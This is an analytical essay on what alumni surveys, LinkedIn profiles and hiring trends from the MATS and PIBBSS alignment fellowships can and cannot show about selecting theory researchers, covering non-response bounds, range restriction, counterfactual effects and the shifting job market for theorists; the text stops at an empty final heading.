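# Alumni outcomes from alignment fellowships as evidence about selecting theorists

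## What alumni data would have to show to guide the choice of theorists

Alignment fellowships are funded programs, usually lasting about three months, that place newcomers with established researchers in AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems pursue what people intend. Organisers later report where their alumni went, and people choosing the next intake would like to learn from those reports. It is especially hard to choose theorists, who work on alignment mainly by argument, definition and proof, with little experimental feedback. The most relevant programs are MATS, the largest, and PIBBSS, which recruits from other disciplines.

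### The two programs

MATS runs in Berkeley and London, in cohorts of ten to twelve weeks. It offers the January 2027 cohort a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, a compute budget and a research manager. Mentors come from AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and from nonprofits such as Redwood Research. Applicants range from mathematicians to policy staff, and need no machine-learning background if they can show research potential some other way. The summer 2026 cohort was the largest to that date, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about three quarters stay on for one.

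The program was much narrower at first. In December 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) described a trial of "ML Alignment Theory Scholars", meant to increase the number of people working on alignment theory. Evan Hubinger was the only mentor. For their last task, participants each distilled and expanded an existing piece of writing, usually a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research.

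By late 2022 SERI listed 17 mentors, including theorists such as John Wentworth, Nate Soares and Vanessa Kosoy and empirical researchers such as Neel Nanda and Owain Evans. SERI mixed them deliberately because it considered the field "pre-paradigmatic" and wanted to back many research agendas, so that they would not all fail together. MATS reported that 52% of fellows' presentations in the winter 2023–24 cohort featured interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. In a later podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, co-executive director Ryan Kidd said the program was about 27% evaluations of AI models, 26% interpretability, 18% oversight and control, 12% "agency", 10% governance and 9% security. Agency was a broad category that included cooperation between AI systems and agent foundations, the mathematical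 study of what agents are and how they reason. Theory in the 2021 sense was therefore some part of that 12%, plus any theoretical work in the interpretability streams. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *SERI MATS*, the initials MATS now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security.

Kidd also explained that a committee of 20 to 40 senior researchers and heads of organisations rates the people who apply to be mentors, and that those ratings largely determine which subjects get places, with some adjustment for breadth. The number of theorists among the alumni thus depends heavily on the choice of mentors, which is made before anyone reads a fellow's application.

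PIBBSS (originally Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) has run since 2022. The organisation behind it has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt) but keeps the old name for the fellowship. The program lasts about three months, takes about 20 people and is aimed at PhD students and postdocs in fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, philosophy and political theory. By mid-2026 PIBBSS counted more than 73 alumni. In the 2023 round, 11 mentors worked with most of the 18 fellows, and a handful of fellows worked alone. *Retrospective*, by the organisers Nora and Dusan, lists a mix of projects. One fellow looked for an algorithm for updateless decision-making, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it saw its evidence. Another wrote on tort law as a way to reduce catastrophic risk, and a third, who had studied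 army ants, ran experiments on what groups of language models can do that single ones cannot. A PIBBSS alumnus may therefore be a theorist, but having attended the program does not establish that.

### Who counts as a theorist

MATS groups its streams, each made up of the fellows working with one mentor or team, into broad tracks, one of which is Theory. It describes that track's methods as largely "paper, pen, and proof", and wants people who will keep working on problems where "the right formalization is itself part of the work". One agent foundations stream studies when humans can justifiably trust an AI system. A fellow on that problem has to define "trust" and "justifiably" mathematically and then prove something from the definitions. A referee can check the proof line by line but has no comparable procedure for checking whether the definition captures trust.

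In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith draws the same distinction. He calls research conceptual when it can't be evaluated mainly by experiments or formal methods, so evaluators have to rely on thinking and arguing. The amount of insight the work took doesn't matter, so Einstein's relativity isn't conceptual in this sense, because people could test it by prediction and mathematics. Carlsmith also counts mathematics as a "normal" science. His examples of conceptual work in alignment include attempts to formalise agency, early proposals for supervising AI systems through debate, and the 2019 analysis by Hubinger and colleagues of how training might produce a model with goals of its own. By this standard, the fellow's proof about trust is normal science and the choice of definitions is conceptual research, though the same person may do both.

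The Theory track is wider than either description suggests. It includes:

- the Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley nonprofit that wants mathematically strong fellows to help explain the behavior of neural networks;
- a stream on singular learning theory, which applies the geometry of statistical models to how neural networks learn, and whose mentors want people ready to run machine-learning experiments;
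- a stream on AI welfare, concerned with what it takes for a being to matter morally and how one could tell whether an AI system qualifies;
- a stream on security that covers benchmarks and provable defenses;
- a stream on collective intelligence and foresight, whose mentor would consider lawyers, historians and game developers.

An analyst who takes everyone marked "Theory" as a theorist will be averaging over all of these.

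The Theory label is also recent. According to Kidd, MATS used to sort its streams by subject and only recently regrouped them by kind of work and person, so fellows from earlier cohorts have tags such as "agency" or "interpretability". Kidd also sorts people by role, with "connectors" who turn theoretical arguments into new empirical programs and "iterators" who advance existing programs by experiment. A connector may do excellent conceptual work and never be listed under Theory. Anyone who wants to track theorists as a group therefore has to read what each fellow worked on and classify them by hand.

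The mentors' stated criteria are at least specific enough to test. The mentor of the trust stream thinks a candidate's fit is roughly proportional to philosophical skill *times* mathematical skill. An applicant who scores 5 out of 10 on both skills has the same total as one who scores 9 and 1, but the products are 25 and 9. If the mentor is right, a selection formula that adds the scores will overrate applicants who are strong in only one skill, and a study that examines each skill separately will miss much of the pattern. This is only a rule of thumb until someone compares it with what such applicants went on to do.

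### Picking well and teaching well

MATS states that 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. That figure doesn't by itself show that the program is good at choosing people. Suppose a fellowship admits 20 of 200 applicants, and five years later all 20 are doing good research. At least three different histories could have led to that result.

| What happened | The 20 admitted | The same 20, had there been no program | The 180 rejected |
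|---|---|---|---|
| It picked well | 20 succeed | 20 succeed | 18 succeed |
| It taught well | 20 succeed | 2 succeed | 18 succeed |
| It did neither | 20 succeed | 20 succeed | 180 succeed |

In the first history, the organisers selected people who would have succeeded anyway. In the second, choosing at random would have worked just as well, because one in ten applicants would have succeeded without training, whether or not they were selected, and the training produced the other successes. In the third, the field had such a shortage of people that every applicant found a way in.

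Alumni data fill only the first column of numbers, which is the same in every row. Tracking down the rejected applicants would distinguish the third history from the first two, but not the first two from each other, because in both of them all 20 alumni and 18 of the 180 rejected applicants succeed. Those two differ in the counterfactual column, which shows what would have happened to the same people without the program, and nobody can observe that. The nearest substitute is to admit by lottery among applicants who look equally promising and compare the winners with the losers.

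Using alumni outcomes to choose theorists involves two separate questions. The selection question is which applicants, judged by what the program knew when they applied, will later do good work. The program-effect question is how much taking part changed what a person went on to do. A good answer to one can be a poor guide to the other. For example, organisers who judge talent very well could still give all 20 places in a program to people who did not need them. A fellowship that wants to make the largest difference would look for applicants whose prospects it can change most, and those may not be the applicants most likely to succeed.

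### The chain of records

To guide the selection of theorists, a study needs data on what all applicants, including those rejected, were like when they applied, what the program decided, and what work they were doing several years later. For those admitted, it also needs data on how they performed in the program.

The reason is partly the one in the table and partly statistical. Suppose a test score correlates at 0.5 with the quality of later work across all applicants, and the program admits the top 5% on that score. The correlation *r* among those admitted shrinks to

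*r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)*

where *u* is the spread of scores among the admitted divided by the spread among all applicants. If scores follow a bell curve, *u* is about 0.37 and the correlation drops to about 0.2. Statisticians call this range restriction. An analyst who saw only alumni would think the test close to useless, although the program had already got most of the good out of it at the door.

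Most of the evidence is about what people did after the program. An alumni survey records the present work of admitted people who chose to answer, and if people with good news are more likely to answer, the results will make the program look better than it is (non-response bias). Career profiles give more detail on the later work of a few people who stayed visible in the field. They have survivorship bias, because a profile of a successful theorist who once studied physics leaves out the physicists who tried the same thing and left. Organisers' retrospectives add fellows' projects, mentors' opinions and first destinations after the program. Studies with a comparison group add later outcomes for people who were not admitted. Application records are the only source that starts at the application stage, and they become useful for selection once someone links them to outcomes.

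*MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 analyses, joins applications from five MATS cohorts to mentor evaluations, alumni publications and a 2025 alumni survey. One part, *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, connects applications to mentors' ratings of a fellow's domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. It treats those ratings as the right benchmark for a program that wants fellows who perform well. That is reasonable for performance during the program, but using the ratings to choose people for a career assumes that they also predict later work, which needs its own test. Another part, *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, examines later work using a tracker with 584 entries. It cautions that mentor fit, the project and later opportunities all affect whether a fellow publishes after admission,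 and that publishing is only one kind of impact.

The joined records do not include the later careers of rejected applicants. Some of these people reappear when they apply again, but *MATS fellow selection* itself warns that their better results may reflect persistence as much as improvement.

### Why theory is the hardest case

The first obstacle is time. MATS expects theory outputs to take longer than empirical ones, and it expects many Theory fellows to keep refining their results after the program. In August 2026 it opened a separate Residency of 6 to 24 months, reasoning that foundational problems often take years of concentrated effort. But most alumni records are young. MATS counted 446 fellows while it was taking applications for summer 2026 and 631 alumni by that August, so nearly three in ten were added within about a year, and any theorists among them do not yet have a record of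 work "several years later".

There are also few theorists, and they graduate into a small job market. *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that only 36 of the 126 people offered places in summer 2026 had chosen Theory as one of their tracks. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts technical AI safety at 620 full-time equivalents. It lists ten at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long the best-known employer in agent foundations, and gives 2024 as the year MIRI closed in that category. A fellow who moved from theory to experiments that year may have done so because a major employer had stopped hiring theorists. A table of alumni jobs would not distinguish that fellow from one who moved because they were not good enough at theory.

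Even with long follow-up and many alumni, someone has to judge whose work was good. In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research "especially difficult to evaluate" and set up a review of five papers on agent foundations that MIRI considered among its best. It gave $500,000 despite strong reservations. When it renewed the support with $3.75 million over three years, Open Philanthropy recalled two doubts, one about the technical quality of the work and one about whether the approach was worth pursuing compared with others. MIRI attributed part of the disagreement over the second to its own pessimism about aligning advanced AI without new paradigms more principled than present machine learning. More careful refereeing does not remove a difference like that, so the two organisations could have agreed on every proof by a young theorist in 2016 and still rated the theorist very differently.

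*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a general explanation of why such disputes last. The paper is about alignment research done by AI, but its argument also applies to human work. It distinguishes "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on the answer, from "fuzzy" ones, such as judging what a paper implies, where reasonable experts may differ. Science recovers from bad judgement mostly because later tests expose it. This happens less reliably in psychology than in physics, because psychological claims are harder to verify. Conceptual alignment research gets even fewer such tests, so a mistaken judgement about a theorist can go uncorrected for a long time.

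There is some basis for judging theorists' work. Carlsmith observes that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on what counts as a good argument or a forceful objection, even when they disagree about the conclusions. He also notes that some alignment theory, including early ideas about deceptive models, has become testable as AI systems have improved, so a judge in 2026 can have more evidence about a theorist's 2019 work than was available when it appeared. To develop a usable measure of theorists' success, researchers could give the same body of work to judges from rival schools, without the author's name, and publish how far the judges agreed. If they hardly agreed, no trait on an application form could predict their verdicts with any accuracy.

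## Surveys that ask alumni what they do now

In 2024 MATS published the first detailed survey of its alumni, covering its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. In early to mid 2024, 72 people responded. They were 46% of the alumni, which implies a total of about 157. Some had finished about two years earlier and others less than a year earlier. The highest qualification was a bachelor's degree for 40% of respondents, a master's for 40%, and a PhD for 20%.

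Asked to categorize their current work, 49% of respondents chose "Working/interning on AI alignment/control" and 29% chose "Conducting alignment research independently". One person (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities, making AI systems more powerful rather than safer. Since the program, 54% had got past the first round of interviews for at least one job, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. Sixty-eight percent had published alignment research, most often (45%) as a post on LessWrong, a discussion site where much alignment theory first appears.

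MATS originally reported the 1.4% as 7%. It had counted five people, but two of them had not completed the program by the cutoff date. Two more had first answered in September 2024, too late for the data behind the statistics, so removing all four left one. In its correction, MATS noted that adding the late pair back would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but thought this would mislead because several other alumni had also answered late. The label was also doubtful. Of the three people who met the cutoff, one was on Anthropic's pretraining team, one described the job as both alignment and pretraining, and one worked on startups meant to boost AI safety. Any count of theorists would be just as fragile, because there are so few that one or two decisions about individuals could double or halve it.

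### Theorists in the replies

None of the answer categories separated theory from experiment. A mathematician at MIRI and an engineer running experiments at Anthropic could both have chosen "alignment/control". A reader has to look for theorists in the free-text replies that MATS quoted, which include a few. One person was doing what they called "prosaic agent foundations" with a team at MIRI. A graduate student planned to keep applying game theory and decision theory to AI safety. Another person, asked whether MATS had done any harm, said they had missed programming practice. They added that this practice would not have been useful for ARC, the Alignment Research Center, and that without MATS they would probably have had to spend time on agent foundations later.

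Other replies are harder to classify. One respondent wanted to work out how to split neural networks into parts so that interpretability research could start properly. The eventual aim was to let work on agent foundations, and then on alignment, start properly too. This respondent's daily work is interpretability, but its purpose is theoretical. Another had a postdoc on an unrelated subject and thought about alignment in their spare time.

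The postdoc's situation is probably more common among theorists than among experimenters, because someone can keep working on a definition or a proof without a lab or a compute budget. A list of job titles would show the postdoc as having left the field. The independent researchers are a mixed group too. Theorists may well be over-represented among them, because few organisations employ theorists, but the category would also include people living on grants because they can't find a job. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and had found short-term grants too stressful.

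Readers can't calculate proportions from the quotations because MATS chose them as illustrations. MATS also reported respondents' degrees only for the group as a whole, so readers can't tell whether those with PhDs were more likely to be working in alignment than those without, let alone whether that held for theorists. The survey therefore provides almost no evidence about selection, even for empirical researchers.

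### What the other 85 alumni might be doing

Going by the survey alone, 56 of about 157 alumni were in alignment: 35 in jobs or internships and 21 working independently. If none of the 85 who stayed silent were in alignment, the true share was 36%. If all of them were, it was 90%. In general,

*true share = rp + (1 − r)q*

where *r* is the response rate (0.46), *p* is the share of respondents in alignment (0.78) and *q* is the share among people who did not respond. Since *q* could be anything from 0 to 1, the distance between the two bounds is always 1 − *r*, here 54 percentage points. The answers that people give move both bounds up or down together, and only more answers bring them closer.

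Applying the 78% to all alumni assumes that *q* is also 78%. If the alumni who didn't respond were half as likely as the respondents to be in alignment, the share among all alumni was 57%. *q* may be lower than 78% because people with good news may be more eager to share it, and those who have left the field may not open an email from MATS. But busy researchers may not open it either, and some unhappy alumni did reply. One called the experience slightly negative and said it had slowed their involvement in AI safety. Another thought that without MATS they would probably not have gone into technical research, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better. *q* is probably below 78%, but we can't tell from the survey by how much.

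With modest effort, MATS could have narrowed the range a lot by randomly picking 20 of the 85 alumni who didn't respond and following up until staff knew what all 20 were doing. If 12 of them had been in alignment, the estimate for all alumni would have been about 68%, give or take ten points. Twenty more volunteers would have helped much less, because the survey had already reached the kind of people who volunteer.

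The difficulty is worse for theorists because the groups are smaller. If a program had 12 theorists, 5 answered its survey, and all 5 were still doing theory, the organisers could truthfully report that 100% of responding theorists had stayed. The share of all 12 who stayed could be anywhere from 42% to 100%.

### The 2025 survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and later analysed the results in *MATS fellow selection*. The survey received 123 responses. A few months later MATS gave its total as 446 fellows, so the response rate was probably around 28%. Because the alumni who didn't respond could have given any answer, the upper and lower bounds on any share of all alumni would be about 72 percentage points apart. MATS describes the sample as heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni.

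The analysis covers the 106 of the 123 whose latest cohort was 4.0 or later, because MATS has application data only from that point. It therefore leaves out the first three programs, including the 2021 trial devoted to alignment theory. Cohort numbers ending in .1 are extension phases, so someone who attended 7.0 and then stayed on appears under 7.1. The table gives numbers of people, calculated from MATS's percentages.

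| Latest cohort | Respondents | Any publication | Top conference paper | Received funding | AI safety organisation | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 5.0 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 5.1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6.0 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 10 |
| 6.1 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| 7.0 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| 7.1 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 14 |
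| 8.0 | 15 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 13 |
| 8.1 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 17 | 18 |

The publication column mostly reflects how much time people had had to publish. Cohort 8.0 was the summer 2025 program, so its members answered during the program or within weeks of its end. Only 12 of the 33 people in the last two rows had published, compared with 56 of the 73 people above them, but this difference is weak evidence that MATS had got much worse at picking people. MATS also treated a missing answer as a "no", which may have lowered the publication and funding figures slightly.

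The last two columns can't both be right if they mean what their headings suggest. They list 101 of the 106 respondents at an AI safety organisation and 86 at a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced models, so at least 81 people would have to be in both groups. Some overlap makes sense, because a person on Anthropic's alignment team could tick both boxes. But the last row lists all 18 people at a frontier lab, although they had only just gone on to MATS's own extension. The frontier lab total also looks too high. If 81% of all 446 fellows worked at frontier labs, the labs alone would employ about 360 of them. In its call for applicants to the ninth program, MATS counted more than 200 alumni across a group of organisations that included the frontier labs, a government institute and several nonprofits.

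People on the extension may have named both MATS and their mentor's company as their employer. That could account for the newest rows, but not for why 10 of the 11 people under 6.0 are listed at a frontier lab. A coding error is more likely. If the analysis counted any non-blank entry as a "yes", both columns would be near 100% for every cohort, roughly as they are. This is a guess, but the table also doesn't match MATS's commentary, which gives the share at safety organisations as "50–80%+". The lowest share in any row is 5 out of 6, or 83%. Until MATS checks the original replies, it is best to ignore both columns.

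The commentary also doesn't match the data on how MATS helped. Alumni most often mentioned increased research or technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24), a mentor's reference (21) and one-to-one support from MATS staff (13). Yet according to MATS, professional connections and a stronger résumé "dominate the list", and alumni named skills less often. This is right only if the résumé, the connections and the reference count as one group, with 75 mentions. But that total depends on how MATS wrote the question, which offered one option for skill and three for reputation and contacts. Skill also led in the 2024 survey, which had asked how MATS helped people get through job applications, at 49% against 38% for "legible career capital", meaning achievements that an employer can easily recognise.

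The ranking matters for judging the programs' effect because a fellow who gained skill can do better work, while one who gained a line on a résumé may have taken a job that an equally good person would otherwise have got. Neither survey shows which was more common among theorists.

### How MATS arrived at 80%

The best-known figure about MATS alumni, that about 80% work in AI safety, probably rests on more than surveys. When a reader asked in 2024 how many alumni had gone to AI companies, MATS replied that the survey data were incomplete and that it was researching each person's job separately. Most of that information was public.

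The claim has changed over time. In 2025 MATS said that 80% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. When MATS advertised the summer 2026 program, it dropped the date limit, saying that "about 80% of alumni" worked directly in the field, and gave a total of 446 fellows. Kidd went further in January 2026, telling The Cognitive Revolution that 80% of those 446 had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, though he added that some were independent researchers with grant funding, which few people would call a permanent job. MATS still gave a figure of about 80% when it had supported more than 500 researchers, and again at 527 in *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, a 2026 version of its homepage. By August 2026 the homepage, now titled *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, gave a share of 75% and a total of 631 participants.

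Elsewhere MATS limits the 75% to alumni who finished before 2026. That is nearly the same group as the 446 Kidd was talking about, so the share appears to have fallen from 80% to 75% in a few months. Some people may have left the field, or MATS may have counted more strictly. The simplest explanation is that the 80% originally covered only people who had graduated before 2025, who had had longer to find work, and that MATS kept using the figure after dropping that restriction. Limiting the 75% to alumni who finished before 2026 also lowers the number of people it represents, from 473 (three quarters of 631) to about 335 (three quarters of 446).

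The other unknown is how MATS handled alumni it couldn't trace. If it traced everyone, non-response isn't a problem. If it traced 60% of alumni and 80% of those were in AI safety, the true share is between 48% and 88%. Kidd also said he thought about 98% of alumni were employed in some capacity. If he meant 98% of all 446, MATS must know what nearly everyone is doing, and non-response can shift the 80% by only a couple of points. If he meant 98% of the alumni MATS had traced, the figure doesn't show how many it traced.

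University careers offices have a standard way of reporting graduate outcomes. Harvard Kennedy School's *Class 2025 Employment Snapshot* gives a survey response rate of 67% and, separately, a "knowledge rate" of 86%, which adds graduates whose situation staff learned from other sources. It also defines "settled" as employed, studying further, running for office or not looking for work. If MATS reported a knowledge rate and defined "working in AI safety", readers could quickly work out the bounds on its figure.

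Even if the 80% figure were accurate, it would not show how many theorists stayed in theory, as two alumni on MATS's homepage illustrate. Thomas Larsen worked with the theorists John Wentworth and Nate Soares, and continued at MIRI. He then founded an advocacy organisation, the Center for AI Policy, and now works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. Johannes Treutlein co-wrote a conceptual paper on the risks of AI systems that only make predictions, then a theoretical one on how to reward such systems for honesty. He began a PhD, and since 2024 has worked on alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, which involves a lot of experiments. Both are successes by MATS's measure, but someone predicting who will still be doing theory in five years would have to count both as having at least partly left it.

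The mix of fellows has changed too. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a critic complained that the typical MATS participant had been getting worse for several cohorts and that many could no longer explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd disagreed, replying that measures of technical ability had risen and that the critic had instead noticed a shift from theoretical to empirical mentors and research agendas. He also thought that the people he calls connectors had become a smaller share of each cohort, though probably a larger number overall.

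A change in the mix of theorists and empirical researchers can change a pooled figure even if neither group fares any differently. Suppose that 60% of theorists and 85% of empirical researchers stay in AI safety. A program with equal numbers of each would report 72.5%, and one in which a tenth of the fellows were theorists would report 82.5%, although theorists did equally well in both.

### Would it have happened anyway?

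Both surveys also asked people to judge what MATS had done for them. In 2024, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. This presumably means 78% of the 49 or so respondents who had published, or about 38 people, since only 68% of respondents had published anything. MATS describes the figure as a share of respondents.

The wording makes it easy to credit MATS, since almost any paper "possibly" would not exist if its author had spent the summer elsewhere. MATS also combined this answer with a stronger one, so a reader can't tell how many people chose the stronger one. Far fewer thought that MATS had brought the publication forward by more than six months (10%) or by one to six months (14%), and 8% said it had made the quality "much higher". Respondents did not always treat the answers as alternatives. One person who had organised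 two conferences on singular learning theory and alignment gave three answers that can't all be true, even if they refer to different conferences: probably no version would have happened without MATS, MATS sped the outcome up by less than six months, and MATS sped it up by more than six months.

A more basic problem is that the question was about a paper, when the people running a program need to know about the fellow who wrote it. A fellow who wrote a proof with a MATS mentor may be right that nobody would have written it otherwise, but the same fellow might have spent those months on a different proof, perhaps a better one. Larsen's account on the homepage is unusually useful because he describes what he would have done instead. Without MATS, he would have been studying infra-Bayesianism alone, because he liked mathematics. Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how agents can learn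 about a world too complex for them to model fully. He estimates that MATS helped him learn about alignment more than three times as fast. It also gave him a view of which problems mattered, which may be part of the reason he no longer works on theory.

Founders' claims about MATS's effect varied widely in strength. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Another, writing about Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training, found the effect very hard to judge. This respondent thought a similar research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, and guessed that the founders had accelerated it by more than a year. The second claim is easier to believe and closer to MATS's stated aim. In a response to an outside evaluation, Kidd explained that MATS emphasises acceleration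 over conversion because researchers take a long time to develop, many drop out, and they often need an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors.

Respondents also had some reason to answer favourably, because they were writing to an organisation that could still help them, and 39% said they would benefit from job recommendations. However honest they were, most could not know what they would have done without the program. Their answers are reasonable evidence that alumni value the program, but weak evidence about how much it changed and no evidence about which applicants it changed most.

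### What only alumni can report

Surveys can collect information that no public record holds. A staff member searching the web would have found the postdoc's university page, but would not have learned that the postdoc still thought about alignment in the evenings. A search also would not turn up failed job applications, or the 63% of respondents who met a research collaborator through MATS. Public records also rarely show regret. One engineer thought they might have improved more by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder. Another respondent would rather have attended a year later, after learning more machine learning.

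This matters more for theorists than for most alumni because much of their work is not public for years. An experimenter usually has code or a paper to show soon after the program, but a theorist with a promising definition and no theorem may have nothing public, and only the theorist can say whether the work is still going on.

The organisers could also ask alumni what share of their research time they spend on argument, definition and proof, and what share on experiments, both now and at the end of the program. The answers would identify theorists without relying on job titles or on tracks that MATS has since renamed. If someone's share of theory had dropped, the organisers could ask why, to distinguish people who had lost a likely employer from those who had stopped believing in the approach.

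MATS surveyed and interviewed a total of 18 fellows about five months after its spring 2024 extension. An interviewer can ask what a fellow means by "independent research". Kidd has suggested a longitudinal study comparing the outcomes of several training programs, including PIBBSS. If the programs asked the same questions at the same intervals, they could pool their data on theorists, who are too few in any one program for percentages to mean much.

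## Jobs and papers as measures of success

Outsiders can look up alumni's jobs and papers without surveying anyone. In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay did this for jobs, using 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former participants in nine fellowships, including MATS, PIBBSS and several AI governance programs. He extracted the data partly with AI tools and decided for himself whether each person worked in AI safety.

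### The LinkedIn profiles

Clay mainly wanted to know how often people go from one fellowship to another.

| Program | Profiles | Did another fellowship | Did one before | Did one after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 45 (20.6%) | 33 | 15 |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 8 (25.8%) | 5 | 3 |
| All nine | 647 | 139 (21.5%) | 80 | 72 |

Eight of the 31 PIBBSS alumni did another fellowship. At the MATS rate, six or seven would have, so the gap between the programs is only one or two people. Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of all alumni did another fellowship. One reader compared them to students who try several internships, and another wondered whether people came back mainly for the funding. Funding is a plausible motive for theorists, because their field has few salaried jobs and a stipend pays for three months of thinking. A second fellowship could mean that a theorist had failed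 to find work, or had found a way to continue the work they wanted to do.

Clay guessed that he had found between a third and a half of all alumni. The 31 PIBBSS profiles are about 42% of the 73 alumni the program had counted by mid-2026, and the 218 MATS profiles are 49% of the 446 fellows MATS was reporting when he published. The missing people are unlikely to be a random sample. One reader pointed out that people who leave AI safety may drop MATS from their profiles because new employers wouldn't recognise the name, and that senior researchers may remove it to get fewer messages from strangers. The reader thought the first explanation more likely. Others, such as theorists in mathematics departments, may have no LinkedIn profile.

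Clay also estimated that 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety, close to MATS's own figure. A third of his profiles came from MATS, which weakens the agreement as evidence. He told readers in replies that he had judged "working in AI safety" by eye, without a formal definition. He also estimated that about 4.5% of alumni, or roughly 30 people, worked at frontier labs but not explicitly on a safety team. Some of them may still do alignment research, since job titles such as "Member of Technical Staff" don't name a team.

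People like the postdoc in MATS's 2024 survey, who thought about alignment in their spare time, are the hardest to classify by eye as retained or not. If six of the 31 PIBBSS alumni were in a similar position, one person's opinion about whether to count them could change the program's retention rate by 19 percentage points.

### Which researchers employers want

Even a perfect record of jobs would partly measure the job market. In early 2024 MATS staff interviewed 31 senior researchers, funders and heads of organisations about the people they needed (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*). The staff used Kidd's categories of connectors and iterators and added "amplifiers", who know enough to do research but are best at managing and communicating.

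Interviewees at AI companies most wanted experienced iterators, who could work through a backlog of experiments. Nonprofits with fewer than ten staff also wanted iterators. Most of these nonprofits had formed around one connector's vision and had little need for a second. Nonprofits with ten to thirty staff were short of amplifiers. According to yams, many interviewees asked for about 50 iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them, and one or two connectors. Academics valued connectors more than the companies and small nonprofits did, but they too wanted iterators most.

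The market was even worse for theorists, because most connectors can also design and run experiments. In a footnote, yams and colleagues wrote that there were few opportunities for people whose theoretical work doesn't start from current machine learning, as in much of agent foundations.

A reader objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. If connectors do their most valuable work by starting new organisations, the organisations that need them don't exist yet and can't be interviewed. The interviews are therefore good evidence about a fellow's chances of finding a job, but much weaker evidence about what the field needs.

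MATS nevertheless decided to favor iterators in its intake, partly because they are easier to identify, train and place. Another reason, independent of placement, was that iterators with enough experience often do well in connectors' jobs. In the same document, MATS warned against judging connectors by their short-term output, and thought that for them the program should be more like a residency than a bootcamp.

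The demand has changed. About 18 months after the interviews, Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that the easiest gain for people building the field was to find more amplifiers. In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. They still strongly preferred iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over routine experimental work. When a reader asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS replied that it had not done so formally but thought they had been directionally right. If employers are right about the next two years, a program that chose its fellows to suit the 2024 market was preparing them for jobs that would soon be scarcer.

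### What happened to the theory jobs

There were few theory employers, so one organisation's decision could change the prospects of a whole cohort. ARC paused hiring for its theory team in January 2024 and expected to resume in the second half of the year. MIRI announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that its top priority was now public communication and policy, because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time.

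MIRI then closed its agent foundations team. It explained in its June 2024 newsletter that its leaders had considered keeping the team as an independent group under MIRI's financial sponsorship but had decided to part ways. A staff member added in the comments that the leaders no longer had enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, but that it was still good that the research existed. MIRI's decision was thus a judgement about the approach rather than the theorists' ability. By 2025, a staff member wrote in a comment on MIRI's (2025) fundraiser, donations that had once paid for alignment papers were paying for work on governance and a book.

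Abram Demski was one of the researchers who lost their jobs. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he wrote that he had been out of work for a little over a month. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him he should carry on with roughly the same research. His main question was when one intelligent system can trust another, including a later version of itself.

Two years later theorists were in demand again. Paul Christiano went back to run ARC, and in *Returning to ARC* (2026) he expected it to grow rapidly and to open another hiring round for researchers within months. At the time, ARC listed only five full-time researchers, including Christiano.

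The larger change was the founding of Resolution, a nonprofit started by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus. In its launch announcement, Resolution observed that alignment had no large organisation focused on theory, and aimed for 40 to 80 staff within two years. It later reported in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $52 million of the grant depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. A job listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board gave a faster schedule of more than 60 staff in six months.

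Resolution also hired an agent foundations team. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen named its members as Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, Kaarel Hänni and himself, and listed trust among their current projects. Someone who followed Demski by job title alone would have recorded him as a theorist at the start of 2024, a dropout that summer and a theorist again in 2026, even though his research plans had hardly changed.

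The new money may take longer to reach recent fellows. Resolution doesn't currently plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring, and its founders acknowledged that this could harm the prospects of early-career researchers. Gillen wrote that the agent foundations team would hire experienced researchers first and interns and junior researchers later. For the next few years, theorists from the early MATS cohorts may therefore find jobs more easily than equally good theorists from recent cohorts.

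### How selecting for jobs squeezes out theorists

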